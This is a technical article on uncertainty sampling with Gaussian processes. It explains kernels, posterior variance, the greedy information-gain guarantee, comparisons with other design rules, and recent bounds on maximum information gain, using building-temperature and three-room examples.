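# Uncertainty sampling with Gaussian processes: how fast it learns a function and what harmful measurements cost

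## Gaussian processes and the uncertainty they assign

Uncertainty sampling is a strategy for learning an unknown function from a limited number of measurements. The learner keeps a statistical model of the function and always measures next where the model's uncertainty is greatest. The strategy suits problems in which every measurement uses time, money or battery power, such as mapping a spatial field with robots or deciding which expensive computer simulation to run next. The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. With a Gaussian process, one can prove how fast the remaining uncertainty shrinks and how good a decision based on the result will be. These proofs assume that the learner can measure anywhere. When a measurement can itself do harm, such as testing a drug dose or a setting on a machine with people nearby, the learner needs a version of the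 strategy that measures only at points it can first show to be safe.

### An unknown function and a budget of measurements

Suppose we want a temperature map of a building. Let f(x) be the temperature at location x, where the locations form a bounded domain with d coordinates. The learner can take T readings. At step t it picks any location x_t and observes y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t, the true temperature plus a random error. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) uses this example with data from a network of 46 sensors at Intel Research Berkeley. Each activation of a sensor draws battery power, so it is better to activate as few as possible. The goal there is to find the hottest spot rather than to map every location, but the modelling is the same.

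Without any assumption about f, the task is impossible, because T readings don't constrain the temperature at any other location. It becomes feasible because nearby places tend to have similar temperatures. A Gaussian process quantifies "nearby" and "similar".

The standard definition of a Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, "any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution" (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, in the textbook chapter *Regression*). Here each random variable is the temperature at one location. Two functions fully specify the process. The mean function gives the expected temperature at each x before any reading. The kernel k(x, x') gives the prior covariance of the temperatures at x and x', so k(x, x) is the prior variance at x. The mean is usually set to zero, which for the building means recording temperatures as deviations from, say, 20 degrees.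 A kernel must be positive definite, meaning that every weighted sum of temperatures has a variance of at least zero.

### What the kernel does to the curves

Two kernels account for most of the theory. Let r be the distance between x and x'. The squared exponential kernel is

k(x, x') = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the lengthscale. Two points one lengthscale apart have correlation 0.61, and at three lengthscales the correlation is down to 0.01. Informally, ℓ is how far one has to walk before the temperature can change much. Functions drawn from this process are infinitely differentiable, which is a strong assumption about a building with doors and radiators in it.

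The Matérn kernels relax that assumption through a second parameter ν, the smoothness. The general formula involves a Bessel function, but for the values in common use it reduces to something simple:

- ν = 1/2: exp(−r/ℓ)
- ν = 3/2: (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)
- ν = 5/2: (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

At ν = 1/2 the curves are continuous but have no slope anywhere. They can be differentiated once at ν = 3/2 and twice at ν = 5/2. As ν goes to infinity, the kernel approaches the squared exponential. Changing ℓ stretches or compresses a curve horizontally, while ν controls how rough it is at small scales.

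A wrong lengthscale ℓ distorts both the fitted function and the estimated noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a process with lengthscale 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, then fitted the same points with wrong lengthscales, adjusting the other parameters to suit the data. With ℓ = 0.3 the estimated noise fell to 0.00005, so the fitted function had to swing sharply between neighbouring readings that differed only through noise, and the error bars grew rapidly away from the data. With ℓ = 3 the estimated noise rose to 0.89 and the fitted function varied slowly. In this case a likelihood comparison clearly favoured the true settings.

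### The posterior, term by term

Now let the readings come in. The model treats the measurement errors as independent Gaussian variables with variance λ², the noise variance. Conditioning the process on T readings gives another Gaussian process, the posterior, whose mean and variance at x are

μ_T(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²_T(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ c(x).

Here y is the list of T readings. The vector c(x) holds the covariance between the temperature at x and the temperature at each measured location. K is the T × T table of covariances among the temperatures at the measured locations, and I is the identity matrix. Adding λ²I adds the noise variance λ² only to the diagonal of K, because each reading's error is independent of the others.

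The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the readings. Readings at locations similar to x tend to get large weights because their entries in c(x) are large. Far from all data, c(x) is nearly zero, so the posterior mean returns to the prior mean. The inverse matrix adjusts the weights for redundancy among the readings and for noise.

The posterior variance at x is the prior variance, k(x, x), minus the amount by which the measurements reduce it. This reduction is never negative.

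In this example, one sensor takes a single reading. The kernel is squared exponential with a lengthscale of 5 metres, the prior has a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, so λ² = 0.25. The matrix is then the single number 1 + λ² = 1.25, and the formulas give the following.

| Distance from the sensor | Posterior mean if it reads 22° | Posterior mean if it reads 19° | Posterior standard deviation, either way |
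|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 21.6° | 19.2° | 0.45° |
| 5 m | 21.0° | 19.5° | 0.84° |
| 10 m | 20.2° | 19.9° | 0.99° |
| 15 m | 20.0° | 20.0° | 1.00° |

Even at the sensor itself, the model's estimate moves only 80% of the way from 20 to the observed value, because the reading is noisy. If the learner puts a second sensor at the same spot, each reading gets a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.8, since the two largely repeat each other. The variance there drops from 0.2 to 0.11. With noise-free sensors, the first reading would have reduced the variance to zero, and the second would have added nothing.

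### The variance ignores the readings

The last column of the table is the same for both readings. This holds in general, because the list y appears in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. So σ²_T(x) depends on where the measurements were taken, but not on the values observed there.

The uncertainty does not depend on the values of the readings, even when they are surprising. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) explains this geometrically. The unknown temperature f(x) is the sum of its best linear prediction from the readings and a remainder that is, by construction, uncorrelated with the readings. Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, the remainder is also independent of the readings, so learning their values cannot change its distribution. The posterior variance is the variance of this remainder.

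Once the measurement locations are known, one can therefore compute the posterior variance everywhere in the environment before taking any measurements. *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) uses this to plan the robots' routes. Srinivas and colleagues point out that if a rule always measures at the point of greatest variance, its choices do not depend on the measured values. The variance's independence from those values is textbook material, but *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) remarks that its consequence for sequential design "is easy to overlook".

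The variance is independent of the measured values only if the kernel and noise variance are fixed. In practice people often re-estimate ℓ and the other parameters as readings arrive, which makes the variance depend on those readings. Now suppose one room houses computer servers and sits at 30 degrees, ten prior standard deviations above the expected value. With the kernel fixed, a reading there shifts the mean a long way but leaves the error bars exactly as narrow as a reading of 20.3 would have. This is correct if the model is right, because such a room hardly ever occurs, but if the model is wrong, the error bars can be badly off. Kanagawa and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the kernel from the observed values.

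The variance also never rises when data arrive, again for a fixed model. This follows from the fact that the posterior is itself a Gaussian process, so one more reading at a location z acts on it just as a first reading acts on the prior. Write k_T(x, z) for the posterior covariance between x and z after T readings. Then

σ²_(T+1)(x) = σ²_T(x) − k_T(x, z)² / (σ²_T(z) + λ²).

After a reading at z, the learner subtracts from the variance at x the square of the posterior covariance between x and z, divided by a positive number. The variance at x therefore falls unless that covariance is zero, in which case it does not change. A reading at z is most useful for x when the values at the two points are still strongly correlated and the noise is low.

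### Two readings of the same formulas

So far f has been a random function. This is one of two ways to understand the model, and the theorems about uncertainty sampling differ according to which one they assume.

In the Bayesian interpretation, the temperature field f is a random draw from the Gaussian process with kernel k, and each measurement has added Gaussian noise of variance λ². The posterior is then the correct conditional distribution of f given the data, and σ²_T(x) is the expected squared error of the map at x.

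In the fixed-function reading, only the noise is random. The building has one fixed, unknown temperature field, whose size under a certain norm is assumed to be at most some number B. *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Iwazaki and Takeno, 2025) states the now standard version, in which the domain is compact and the kernel is known, with k(x, x) at most 1. The errors are independent with mean zero, and their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian. The learner still computes μ_T and σ_T from the same formulas, but Iwazaki and Takeno call the Gaussian assumptions behind them "fictional". The learner also chooses λ², which need not equal the variance of the real sensor errors.

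It is fair to ask why formulas derived from a fiction should be any good. Part of the answer is that the posterior mean has a second derivation with no probability in it. Among all functions g of finite norm, it is the one that minimises

Σ (y_t − g(x_t))² + λ²‖g‖²,

the squared misfit to the readings plus a penalty on the norm. Statisticians call this kernel ridge regression. The standard deviation needs more work: in the fixed-function reading σ_T(x) is not yet a statement about how wrong the map is, and it becomes one only through a confidence interval whose width depends on B.

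### What it means for a function to have norm at most B

Every kernel k defines a space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a norm ‖f‖ on that space. A bump is a function of the form k(·, x₁), the kernel with one argument fixed at x₁. The space consists of weighted sums of bumps and the limits of such sums. A bump with k(x₁, x₁) = 1 has norm 1, and a sum of bumps at x₁, x₂, … with weights a₁, a₂, … has squared norm Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

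The norm measures a function's size and roughness together. |f(x)| is never more than ‖f‖ times the prior standard deviation at x, so a bound B on the norm also caps the function's height. For the kernels above, the squared norm adds up the squared strength of each frequency in f, divided by the strength of that frequency in the kernel. Smooth kernels contain very little high frequency, so high-frequency content in f adds a lot to the norm. For a given strength in f, a frequency's contribution grows like a power of the frequency under a Matérn kernel, but exponentially in the squared frequency under the squared exponential, so far fewer functions have norm at most B under the squared exponential.

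An example from Kanagawa and colleagues can be applied to the temperature along a corridor that runs in a ring around a building, with position x going from 0 to 1 and back to the start. They use a kernel for periodic functions with a smoothness order s, under which the wave √2 cos(2πmx), with m full cycles around the ring, has norm mˢ. With s = 2, a temperature that rises and falls once around the corridor has norm 1, and one that rises and falls ten times by the same number of degrees has norm 100. If the learner assumes the norm is at most B = 5, the first wave is well inside the allowed class, but the second is allowed only if its amplitude is twenty times smaller, about 0.07 degrees instead of 1.4.

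B thus jointly limits how far and how fast the temperature may vary, and it has meaning only once the kernel is specified. B can't be observed directly in the readings, so the learner has to assume a value for it.

For the kernels used here, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has infinite norm with probability one. In the ring corridor, for example, one can build a draw by giving each wave, scaled to norm 1, an independent standard Gaussian coefficient. The first m waves then contribute an expected squared norm of m, which grows without limit because there are infinitely many waves. Kanagawa and colleagues stress that this argument is a heuristic and not a proof, but the conclusion is a theorem. For a Matérn kernel, draws have smoothness of about ν, while functions of finite norm have smoothness ν + d/2. The gap is much smaller for the squared exponential kernel, whose draws lie only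 just outside the space of finite-norm functions. A typical temperature field in the Bayesian reading is therefore too rough for the fixed-function reading under the same kernel, however large B is, so a guarantee proved in one reading needs a separate proof in the other.

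## Measuring where the variance is greatest

With the kernel, the noise variance λ² and a budget of T measurements fixed in advance, uncertainty sampling runs as follows.

1. Compute the posterior variance σ²_(t−1)(x) at every candidate location x. Before the first measurement, this is the prior variance k(x, x).
2. Choose as x_t the location where the variance is largest, breaking ties in any way.
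3. Measure at x_t and record the reading y_t.
4. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out, then compute the posterior mean from all T readings.

Machine learning researchers call this rule uncertainty sampling. Bandit theorists, who study how to find good options through noisy trials, call it maximum variance reduction. Approximation theorists, who usually assume noise-free measurements, call it P-greedy, after the power function P, the noise-free counterpart of the posterior standard deviation. The bandit name is a little misleading, because the learner measures where the variance is greatest, and that measurement may not reduce the variance most across the domain.

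### From statistics to text classifiers and back

The idea is older than these names. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) traces the practice of adding sensors one by one where entropy is highest back to earlier work in spatial statistics, including a 1987 paper by Shewry and Wynn. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a Gaussian's entropy rises with its variance, so the location with the highest entropy also has the highest variance.

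David MacKay brought the idea into machine learning in 1992, in a paper on how a learner should select its own data. Many engineers therefore know the rule as ALM, for "active learning MacKay". The name "uncertainty sampling" comes from Lewis and Gale, who used the technique in 1994 to train text classifiers with fewer hand-labelled documents. In 2000 Seo and colleagues applied MacKay's rule to Gaussian processes and compared it with a rule that reduces the average variance. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) uses MacKay's approach by choosing the points with the highest posterior entropy, which are the points with the largest predictive variance when the noise is Gaussian and the same everywhere.

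Lewis and Gale's classifier estimates the probability that a document belongs to a category, and a person labels the documents whose probability is closest to one half. This measure of uncertainty depends on the labels seen so far, whereas σ²_T(x) does not depend on the readings. A probability of one half can mean that the classifier has seen few similar documents, or that people would disagree about this document however many labels they supplied. Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), in *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design in Machine Learning-Based Building Energy System*, point out that scores computed from class probabilities do not transfer directly to regression, where the output is a number. Results about text classifiers are therefore weak evidence about how well uncertainty sampling works with Gaussian processes.

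A learner doing regression can similarly mistake noise for ignorance if it ranks locations by the variance of the next reading instead of the variance of f. *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (2019) gives this as a reason uncertainty sampling fails in stochastic systems. The two rankings agree when the noise is equal everywhere, because the variance of a reading is σ²_T(x) + λ². But suppose one room has a noise variance of 4, the others have 0.25, and the temperature has a prior variance of 1 throughout. The variance of a reading is always above 4 in the noisy room and never above 1.25 elsewhere, so a learner that ranks by the variance of readings only ever measures in the noisy room.

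### Three rooms in a row

An example with three rooms in a row shows what the rule does and doesn't achieve. The temperature in each room has prior variance 1. Neighbouring rooms have covariance 0.6, and the two end rooms have covariance 0.13, about what a squared exponential kernel gives for equally spaced rooms. The noise variance is λ² = 0.1.

At first all three rooms have the same variance, so the rule allows any of them. Suppose the learner starts in the left room. By the update formula, the variance there falls to 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.091. In the middle room it falls to 1 − 0.6²/1.1 = 0.673, and in the right room only to 1 − 0.13²/1.1 = 0.985. The next measurement therefore goes to the right room. The middle room now has a reading on each side, and its variance drops to 0.415, the largest of the three.

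If the learner starts in the middle room instead, the variance in both end rooms falls to 0.673. Since they tie, the learner measures either one next, and the variance in the other falls only slightly, to 0.622.

| Rooms measured | Largest variance | Average variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One end | 0.985 | 0.583 |
| Middle | 0.673 | 0.479 |
| Both ends | 0.415 | 0.199 |
| Middle and one end | 0.622 | 0.265 |
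| All three | 0.086 | 0.084 |

The middle room is clearly the best choice for a single measurement, but uncertainty sampling does not favour it. The rule selects the point with the largest current variance, without accounting for how the measurement would affect other points. Measuring a point with variance v reduces its variance to vλ²/(v + λ²), which is always below λ², but the rule is not designed to minimise the largest variance that remains across all points.

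Looking one step ahead would not guarantee the best choice of rooms either. A learner who minimises the largest remaining variance at each step starts in the middle, but after two measurements is worse off than one who started at an end, because the best pair of rooms does not include the best single room.

### Why the rule is greedy for information

At each step, uncertainty sampling chooses the measurement that gives the most information about f. The information gain from a set of measurements is the mutual information between the readings and f, which is the entropy of the readings minus the entropy they would still have if f were known. That remaining entropy comes only from the noise.

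A Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ log(2πe v). Given the earlier readings, the next reading at x has variance σ²_(t−1)(x) + λ², and its noise has variance λ². Subtracting one entropy from the other gives the information gained by measuring at x:

½ log(1 + σ²_(t−1)(x) / λ²).

This increases with σ²_(t−1)(x), so the most informative next measurement is at the point of greatest variance. This result holds when λ² is the same everywhere. If the noise varies, the learner should maximise the ratio of the variance to the noise, which also solves the problem of the noisy room.

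The total information gain after T steps is the sum of these terms. In the three-room example, with natural logarithms, a first measurement in any room gains ½ log 11 = 1.20. Measuring both ends gains 2.39, while measuring the middle and one end gains 2.22. Information gain therefore ranks the pairs in the same order as the largest remaining variance does. It does not distinguish between single rooms, even though measuring an end leaves a largest variance of 0.985 and measuring the middle leaves 0.673.

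### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

Finding the T measurements with the greatest total information gain is NP-hard, as Srinivas and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. But the greedy rule provably comes within a constant factor of the best. The reason is a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns. Write F(A) for the information gain from a set A of measurements. F is submodular if, whenever A is contained in a larger set A′,

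F(A with x added) − F(A) ≥ F(A′ with x added) − F(A′).

In words, a new measurement adds at least as much information to a small set as to any larger set containing that small set. This holds for a Gaussian process because, as established earlier, the gain from adding x is ½ log(1 + σ²(x)/λ²) and extra data never raise σ²(x). For example, a first reading in a room gains 1.20, but repeating it gains only another 0.32.

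The guarantee, which Nemhauser and colleagues proved for submodular functions in general in 1978, takes only a few lines. Let OPT be the information gain of the best possible set of T measurements, and let F_t be the gain of the greedy set after t steps. Suppose the learner added all T measurements of the best set to the greedy set. The result would have a gain of at least OPT, since extra measurements never reduce F. By diminishing returns, the T additions together contribute no more than the sum of what each would contribute alone. And none of them alone contributes more than the next greedy choice, F_(t+1) − F_t. Hence

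OPT − F_t ≤ T (F_(t+1) − F_t).

Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/T of the remaining gap to OPT. After T steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/T)ᵀ OPT, which is less than OPT/e, so uncertainty sampling achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible information gain. This maximum information gain is written γ_T, and how fast it grows with T determines how fast the uncertainty shrinks.

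For T = 2, the same formula guarantees 75%. In the three-room example, the unlucky start in the middle room still achieves 2.22 out of 2.39, or 93%.

Diminishing returns can fail for other kinds of measurement. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an example with two fair coins and a third variable that records whether the coins differ. Seeing one coin gives no information about the third variable, but seeing both determines it, so the second observation is worth more than the first. They prove that information gain is submodular if the measurements are independent of one another once the hidden values are known. A Gaussian process with independent noise meets this condition as long as the hidden values are the whole function f. Diminishing returns can still fail if the goal is to learn only one part of f. Krause and colleagues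 construct a case with three jointly Gaussian variables in which one is useless on its own for predicting the target but becomes useful once another has been observed, because it helps to separate the target from a disturbance.

Srinivas and colleagues apply the 1 − 1/e theorem to uncertainty sampling, whereas Krause and colleagues write that it does not apply to the entropy criterion, which selects the same points. Both are right, because Srinivas and colleagues measure success by information gain and Krause and colleagues measure it by entropy. The theorem's proof requires a quantity that never falls as readings are added. Total entropy can fall, because the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative when the noise is small. Information gain subtracts the entropy of the noise from the entropy of each reading, which makes every term positive. For a fixed number of readings T, the two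 totals differ by a constant and so rank all designs identically, but a percentage of the best value is only meaningful for information gain.

The theorem guarantees 63% of the information, but this does not imply 63% of the achievable reduction in the largest variance. Bounding the largest variance needs a further argument.

### Minimising the average variance instead

The main competitor chooses the measurement that most reduces the variance averaged over the domain. Engineers often call it ALC, after David Cohn. From the update formula, a measurement at z reduces the total variance by

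∫ k_T(x, z)² dx / (σ²_T(z) + λ²),

so the learner looks for the point z that maximises this expression. A good choice is one whose value is strongly correlated with the values at many other places. The price is more computation, since the learner has to evaluate an integral for every candidate.

Choosing measurements to minimise the average variance usually gives a more accurate function on average than uncertainty sampling. In *Mercer kernels and integrated variance experimental design*, Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2015) drew 1,000 functions from a Gaussian process on a disc and reconstructed each from up to 40 almost noise-free measurements. Designs that minimised the average variance had clearly lower error than uncertainty sampling, both on the disc and in a five-dimensional ball. The test partly favoured these designs, because for functions drawn from the model, the average variance is the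 expected squared error, so the designs directly minimised the error they were scored on.

Minimising the average variance took little extra computation when the learner chose all the points jointly. For 40 points in the disc, it took 11 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for uncertainty sampling. Choosing the points one at a time to minimise the average variance took 65 seconds, and 125 seconds in five dimensions.

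The average-variance rule does not always reduce the prediction error faster. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to an AI model's scores across a range of capabilities, to avoid testing every one. The average-variance rule reduced the Gaussian process's uncertainty faster there, but both rules reduced the prediction error similarly. In the three-room example, the average-variance rule even leaves a higher average variance after two measurements. It selects the middle room first and ends at 0.265, whereas measuring the two end rooms gives 0.199.

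### Why the measurements go to the edge

Much of the difference in average error comes from the boundary. A point at the edge of the domain has neighbours on only one side, so its variance stays high until the learner measures close to it. On Gorodetsky and Marzouk's disc-shaped domain, uncertainty sampling placed its first points on the boundary, while the average-variance designs spread theirs through the interior.

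A first measurement removes less variance at a boundary than in the interior. In a corridor many lengthscales long, with prior variance 1, noise variance λ² and a squared exponential kernel, a measurement well inside the corridor reduces the total variance by √π ℓ/(1 + λ²). A measurement at an end wall reduces it by half as much, because half of the kernel's range lies outside the corridor. In the corner of a large square room, the reduction is a quarter of that in the interior, and this fraction halves with each further dimension.

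As a different remedy, Krause and colleagues propose maximising the mutual information between the measured and unmeasured locations. At each step, this criterion favours a location that is hard to predict from the existing sensors but would be easy to predict from the remaining unmeasured locations. A point at the edge scores poorly on the second condition. In the three-room example, this criterion also starts in the middle.

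They tested mutual information on temperatures from the Berkeley sensor network and on 45 years of rainfall data from 167 regions of Washington and Oregon. For the temperatures, they trained on three days and tested on the next two. Mutual information predicted better than highest variance in almost all the comparisons. For rainfall, the highest-variance rule often needed several more sensors to reach the same accuracy. However, mutual information requires a good model of how all the locations vary together, and the computation grows quickly with the number of candidates. In Gorodetsky and Marzouk's disc, it took 79 seconds with only 200 candidates and had higher error than the average-variance designs.

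Measurements at the edge of the domain are often a waste if the goal is to reduce the average error. But a learner who wants a guarantee at every location has to reduce the variance at the edges too. The theorems about uncertainty sampling bound the worst-case uncertainty, which is the largest posterior standard deviation anywhere in the domain.

### Is it better than measuring at random?

Uncertainty sampling is usually better than choosing measurements at random. In the three-room example, the largest variance left after two measurements averages 0.66 when the rooms are picked at random, with repeats allowed, and 0.48 under uncertainty sampling with random tie-breaking. *Accelerating engineering design by automatic selection of simulation cases* (2020) compared the two methods on engineering simulations, starting each pair of runs from the same initial points. Random selection had a larger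 average error, and its error varied much more between runs. For someone who can do only one run, the greater consistency of uncertainty sampling may matter as much as its lower average error.

Nguyen and Nghiem tested fourteen ways of choosing data, including highest variance and average variance, on a detailed simulator of building heating and cooling. In the best case across all methods and scenarios, the error was 54% lower than with random control inputs, but the size and consistency of the improvement varied. Takeno, Okura and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributionally Robust Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression* that random sampling and uncertainty sampling both provably shrink the maximum posterior variance.

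Uncertainty sampling is much less useful when accuracy matters in only part of the domain. Qing, Moss and Sachs (2026), in *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights*, study problems such as modelling the energy of a molecule, where low-energy configurations matter most. The locations of these configurations aren't known in advance, because the energy is the function being learned. Their method weights the variance by the estimated importance of each region. On a two-dimensional test function with 40 measurements, it had substantially lower weighted error than uncertainty sampling, random sampling or the unweighted average-variance rule. Uncertainty sampling could not concentrate on the important region because its choices do not depend on the observed values.

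## How fast uncertainty shrinks when measurements are noisy

A short proof bounds the largest posterior variance after T measurements chosen by uncertainty sampling in terms of a single quantity, the maximum information gain γ_T. It was harder to determine how fast γ_T grows with T, which depends on the kernel and the number of dimensions d. Srinivas and colleagues gave the first bounds in 2009, but the exact growth rates, up to constant factors, were not known until 2026.

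### From information gain to the largest variance

In symbols, γ_T is the maximum over all choices of T locations of

½ log det(I + K/λ²),

where det is the determinant and K is the table of covariances among the chosen locations. If the learner takes the measurements one after another, this is the same as adding up the gains ½ log(1 + σ²_(t−1)(x_t)/λ²) from each step.

*Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues, 2021) bounds the largest variance in three steps, assuming the prior variance is at most 1 everywhere.

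1. Limit the total information. Wherever the learner measures, the gains add up to at most γ_T, so Σ log(1 + σ²_(t−1)(x_t)/λ²) ≤ 2γ_T.
2. Convert information into variance. As a function of s, log(1 + s/λ²) is a curve that bends downwards. Between s = 0 and s = 1 it therefore never drops below the straight line joining its two ends, which gives s · log(1 + 1/λ²) ≤ log(1 + s/λ²). Every variance lies between 0 and 1, so we can put each measured variance in place of s and add up: Σ σ²_(t−1)(x_t) ≤ 2γ_T / log(1 + 1/λ²).
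3. Compare the final variances with the measured ones. Take any location x and any step t. The variance at x never rises, so σ²_T(x) ≤ σ²_(t−1)(x). At step t the learner measured where the variance was greatest, so σ²_(t−1)(x) ≤ σ²_(t−1)(x_t). The final variance at x is therefore no larger than any of the T measured variances, and so no larger than their average.

Together these give the main bound:

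max σ²_T(x) ≤ 2γ_T / (T log(1 + 1/λ²)).

Only the third step depends on the rule for choosing points. The first two also hold for a learner who measures only the left-hand room of the three-room example, but the variance in the right-hand room then never drops below 0.983. Finding the exact point of greatest variance may be hard in a large domain, but if the learner always finds a point with at least half the greatest variance, the third step still works and the final bound only doubles.

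The proof uses only the formula for the posterior variance, so it holds whether f is a random draw from the Gaussian process or a fixed function, and whether or not the model is accurate.

### The bound in the three-room example

With few measurements the bound is very loose. In the three-room example, λ² = 0.1 and the best pair of measurements has an information gain of 2.39, so after two measurements the bound on the largest variance is 2 × 2.39 / (2 × log 11) = 0.997, barely below the prior variance of 1. The actual largest variance after measuring both ends is 0.415.

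| Measurements | Bound on the largest variance | Actual largest variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.415 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.086 |
| 30 | 0.179 | 0.0098 |
| 300 | 0.027 | 0.0010 |

Nearly all of the slack comes from the averaging in the third step. The proof averages the two variances at the time of measurement, 1 and 0.985, even though the variances afterwards are much lower. The gap widens with T, from a factor of 2.4 to 27, because the average always includes the high variances from the first few measurements.

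Averaging the variances over time overstates the largest variance by less in a continuous domain. If the largest variance after t measurements falls like t^(−a) for some a below 1, the average of the first T values is about T^(−a)/(1 − a), which is too large by a constant factor but falls at the right rate. In the three rooms, a equals 1 because the learner is just averaging repeated readings from finitely many rooms, and the factor grows like log T.

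Before taking any measurements, the learner can compute exactly how fast its uncertainty will shrink. Srinivas and colleagues even get an upper limit on γ_T this way, by simulating uncertainty sampling and dividing its information gain by 63%, the share of the maximum it is guaranteed to reach. But each such calculation covers only one kernel, one domain and one T. To learn how the budget has to grow with the required accuracy or the number of dimensions, we need a formula for γ_T, even if the resulting bound is loose.

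### How many patterns can T readings reveal?

γ_T grows more slowly than T because later measurements partly repeat the information in earlier ones, so the bound shrinks as T increases. The kernel's eigenvalues determine how much information is repeated.

A continuous kernel on a bounded domain splits into a sum

k(x, x') = Σ s_m φ_m(x) φ_m(x'),

where the φ_m are fixed patterns over the domain, called eigenfunctions, and the eigenvalues s_m are positive numbers in decreasing order. A draw from the Gaussian process is a random mixture of these patterns, in which pattern m has variance s_m.

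In the ring corridor the patterns are waves. With smoothness order s = 2, a wave with m cycles has norm m² and eigenvalue m^(−4). If the learner spreads T readings evenly around the ring, those readings give ½ log(1 + T m^(−4)/λ²) of information about that wave. This is substantial when T m^(−4) exceeds λ² and negligible when T m^(−4) is far below λ². With λ² = 0.25, 100 readings therefore reveal waves of up to about 4 cycles, and doubling that limit to about 9 cycles takes sixteen times as many readings, or 1,600.

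Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, turn this into a general bound. They split the patterns into the first D and all the rest. The first D amount to D unknown numbers, about which T readings can give at most ½ D log(1 + T/(λ²D)) when the prior variance is at most 1. The rest contribute some leftover variance, at most δ_D at any location, and each reading gives at most δ_D/(2λ²) of information about them. So for every D,

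γ_T ≤ ½ D log(1 + T/(λ²D)) + ½ δ_D T/λ².

A large D makes the first term large and the second small. The best choice makes the two about equal.

For a Matérn kernel, the strength at frequency w falls like w^(−(2ν+d)). In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to w grows like w^d, so the m-th pattern has a frequency of about m^(1/d) and an eigenvalue of about m^(−(2ν+d)/d). The leftover variance δ_D is about D^(−2ν/d). Setting D equal to T · D^(−2ν/d) gives D = T^(d/(2ν+d)), and γ_T grows like this D times a power of log T.

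For the squared exponential kernel, the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as exp(−m^(1/d)), apart from constants, so about (log T)^d patterns are enough. Each contributes at most about log T of information, so γ_T grows at most like (log T)^(d+1).

### Settling the growth of γ_T

Srinivas and colleagues had already proved the (log T)^(d+1) bound for the squared exponential kernel. Their Matérn bound was much weaker, growing like T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) apart from a logarithm. With ν = 5/2 in ten dimensions, this exponent is 0.96, compared with 0.67 in the bound of Vakili and colleagues. Because the worst-case uncertainty depends on γ_T/T, guaranteeing half the uncertainty takes about 70 trillion (2⁴⁶) times as many measurements under the older bound and 64 times as many under the newer one, ignoring logarithms.

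However, the newer proof had a gap. It assumes that a single constant limits the height of every pattern φ_m. This is true in the ring corridor, where every wave has height √2, but the patterns on a square floor have no such simple form. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, write that, to their knowledge, nobody has verified the assumption for either kernel. Vakili and colleagues cite a source for it, but that source covers the patterns of a different operator on a larger domain. The assumption doesn't follow from smoothness either, because some smooth kernels have patterns whose height grows without limit.

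*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) avoided the assumption by working on a sphere, where the patterns are well understood, and carrying the result over to ordinary domains. It recovered the exponent d/(2ν+d) for ν above 1/2, with a slightly larger power of log T. In 2026, Iwazaki improved the bound for the squared exponential kernel to (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d.

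Janz and colleagues then removed the remaining logarithm for Matérn kernels and proved that neither rate can be improved by more than a constant factor:

- Matérn, any ν > 0: γ_T grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)).
- Squared exponential: γ_T grows like (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d.

The Matérn result includes ν = 1/2, the roughest of the common kernels, which Iwazaki's bound had left out.

The proof of the upper bounds doesn't use eigenfunctions. It starts from the effective dimension of a set of readings, which is the sum of the final posterior variances at the measured points, divided by λ². The effective dimension counts the patterns that the readings have determined, with partly determined patterns counted as fractions. For example, ten readings in each of the three rooms give an effective dimension of 2.94, just under the number of rooms.

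To bound the effective dimension, Janz and colleagues lay a grid over the domain with about M points along each side. Let ε_M be the largest value that a function of norm 1 can reach anywhere if it is zero at every grid point. The effective dimension is then at most a constant times

M^d + (T/λ²) ε_M².

The first term is the number of grid points, and the second accounts for what the grid misses. For a Matérn kernel, ε_M is at most of order M^(−ν), and balancing the two terms gives (T/λ²)^(d/(2ν+d)). Adding up the effective dimension over all noise levels above the actual one then converts it into information gain.

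The Matérn rate has no logarithm because most of the patterns the readings reveal are only just detectable, so each adds a bounded amount of information. Under the squared exponential kernel, the eigenvalues drop so steeply that most detectable patterns are far above the noise, and each adds about log T of information.

Janz and colleagues prove the lower bounds by constructing sets of measurement points that yield this much information. For a Matérn kernel, the points can form a regular lattice.

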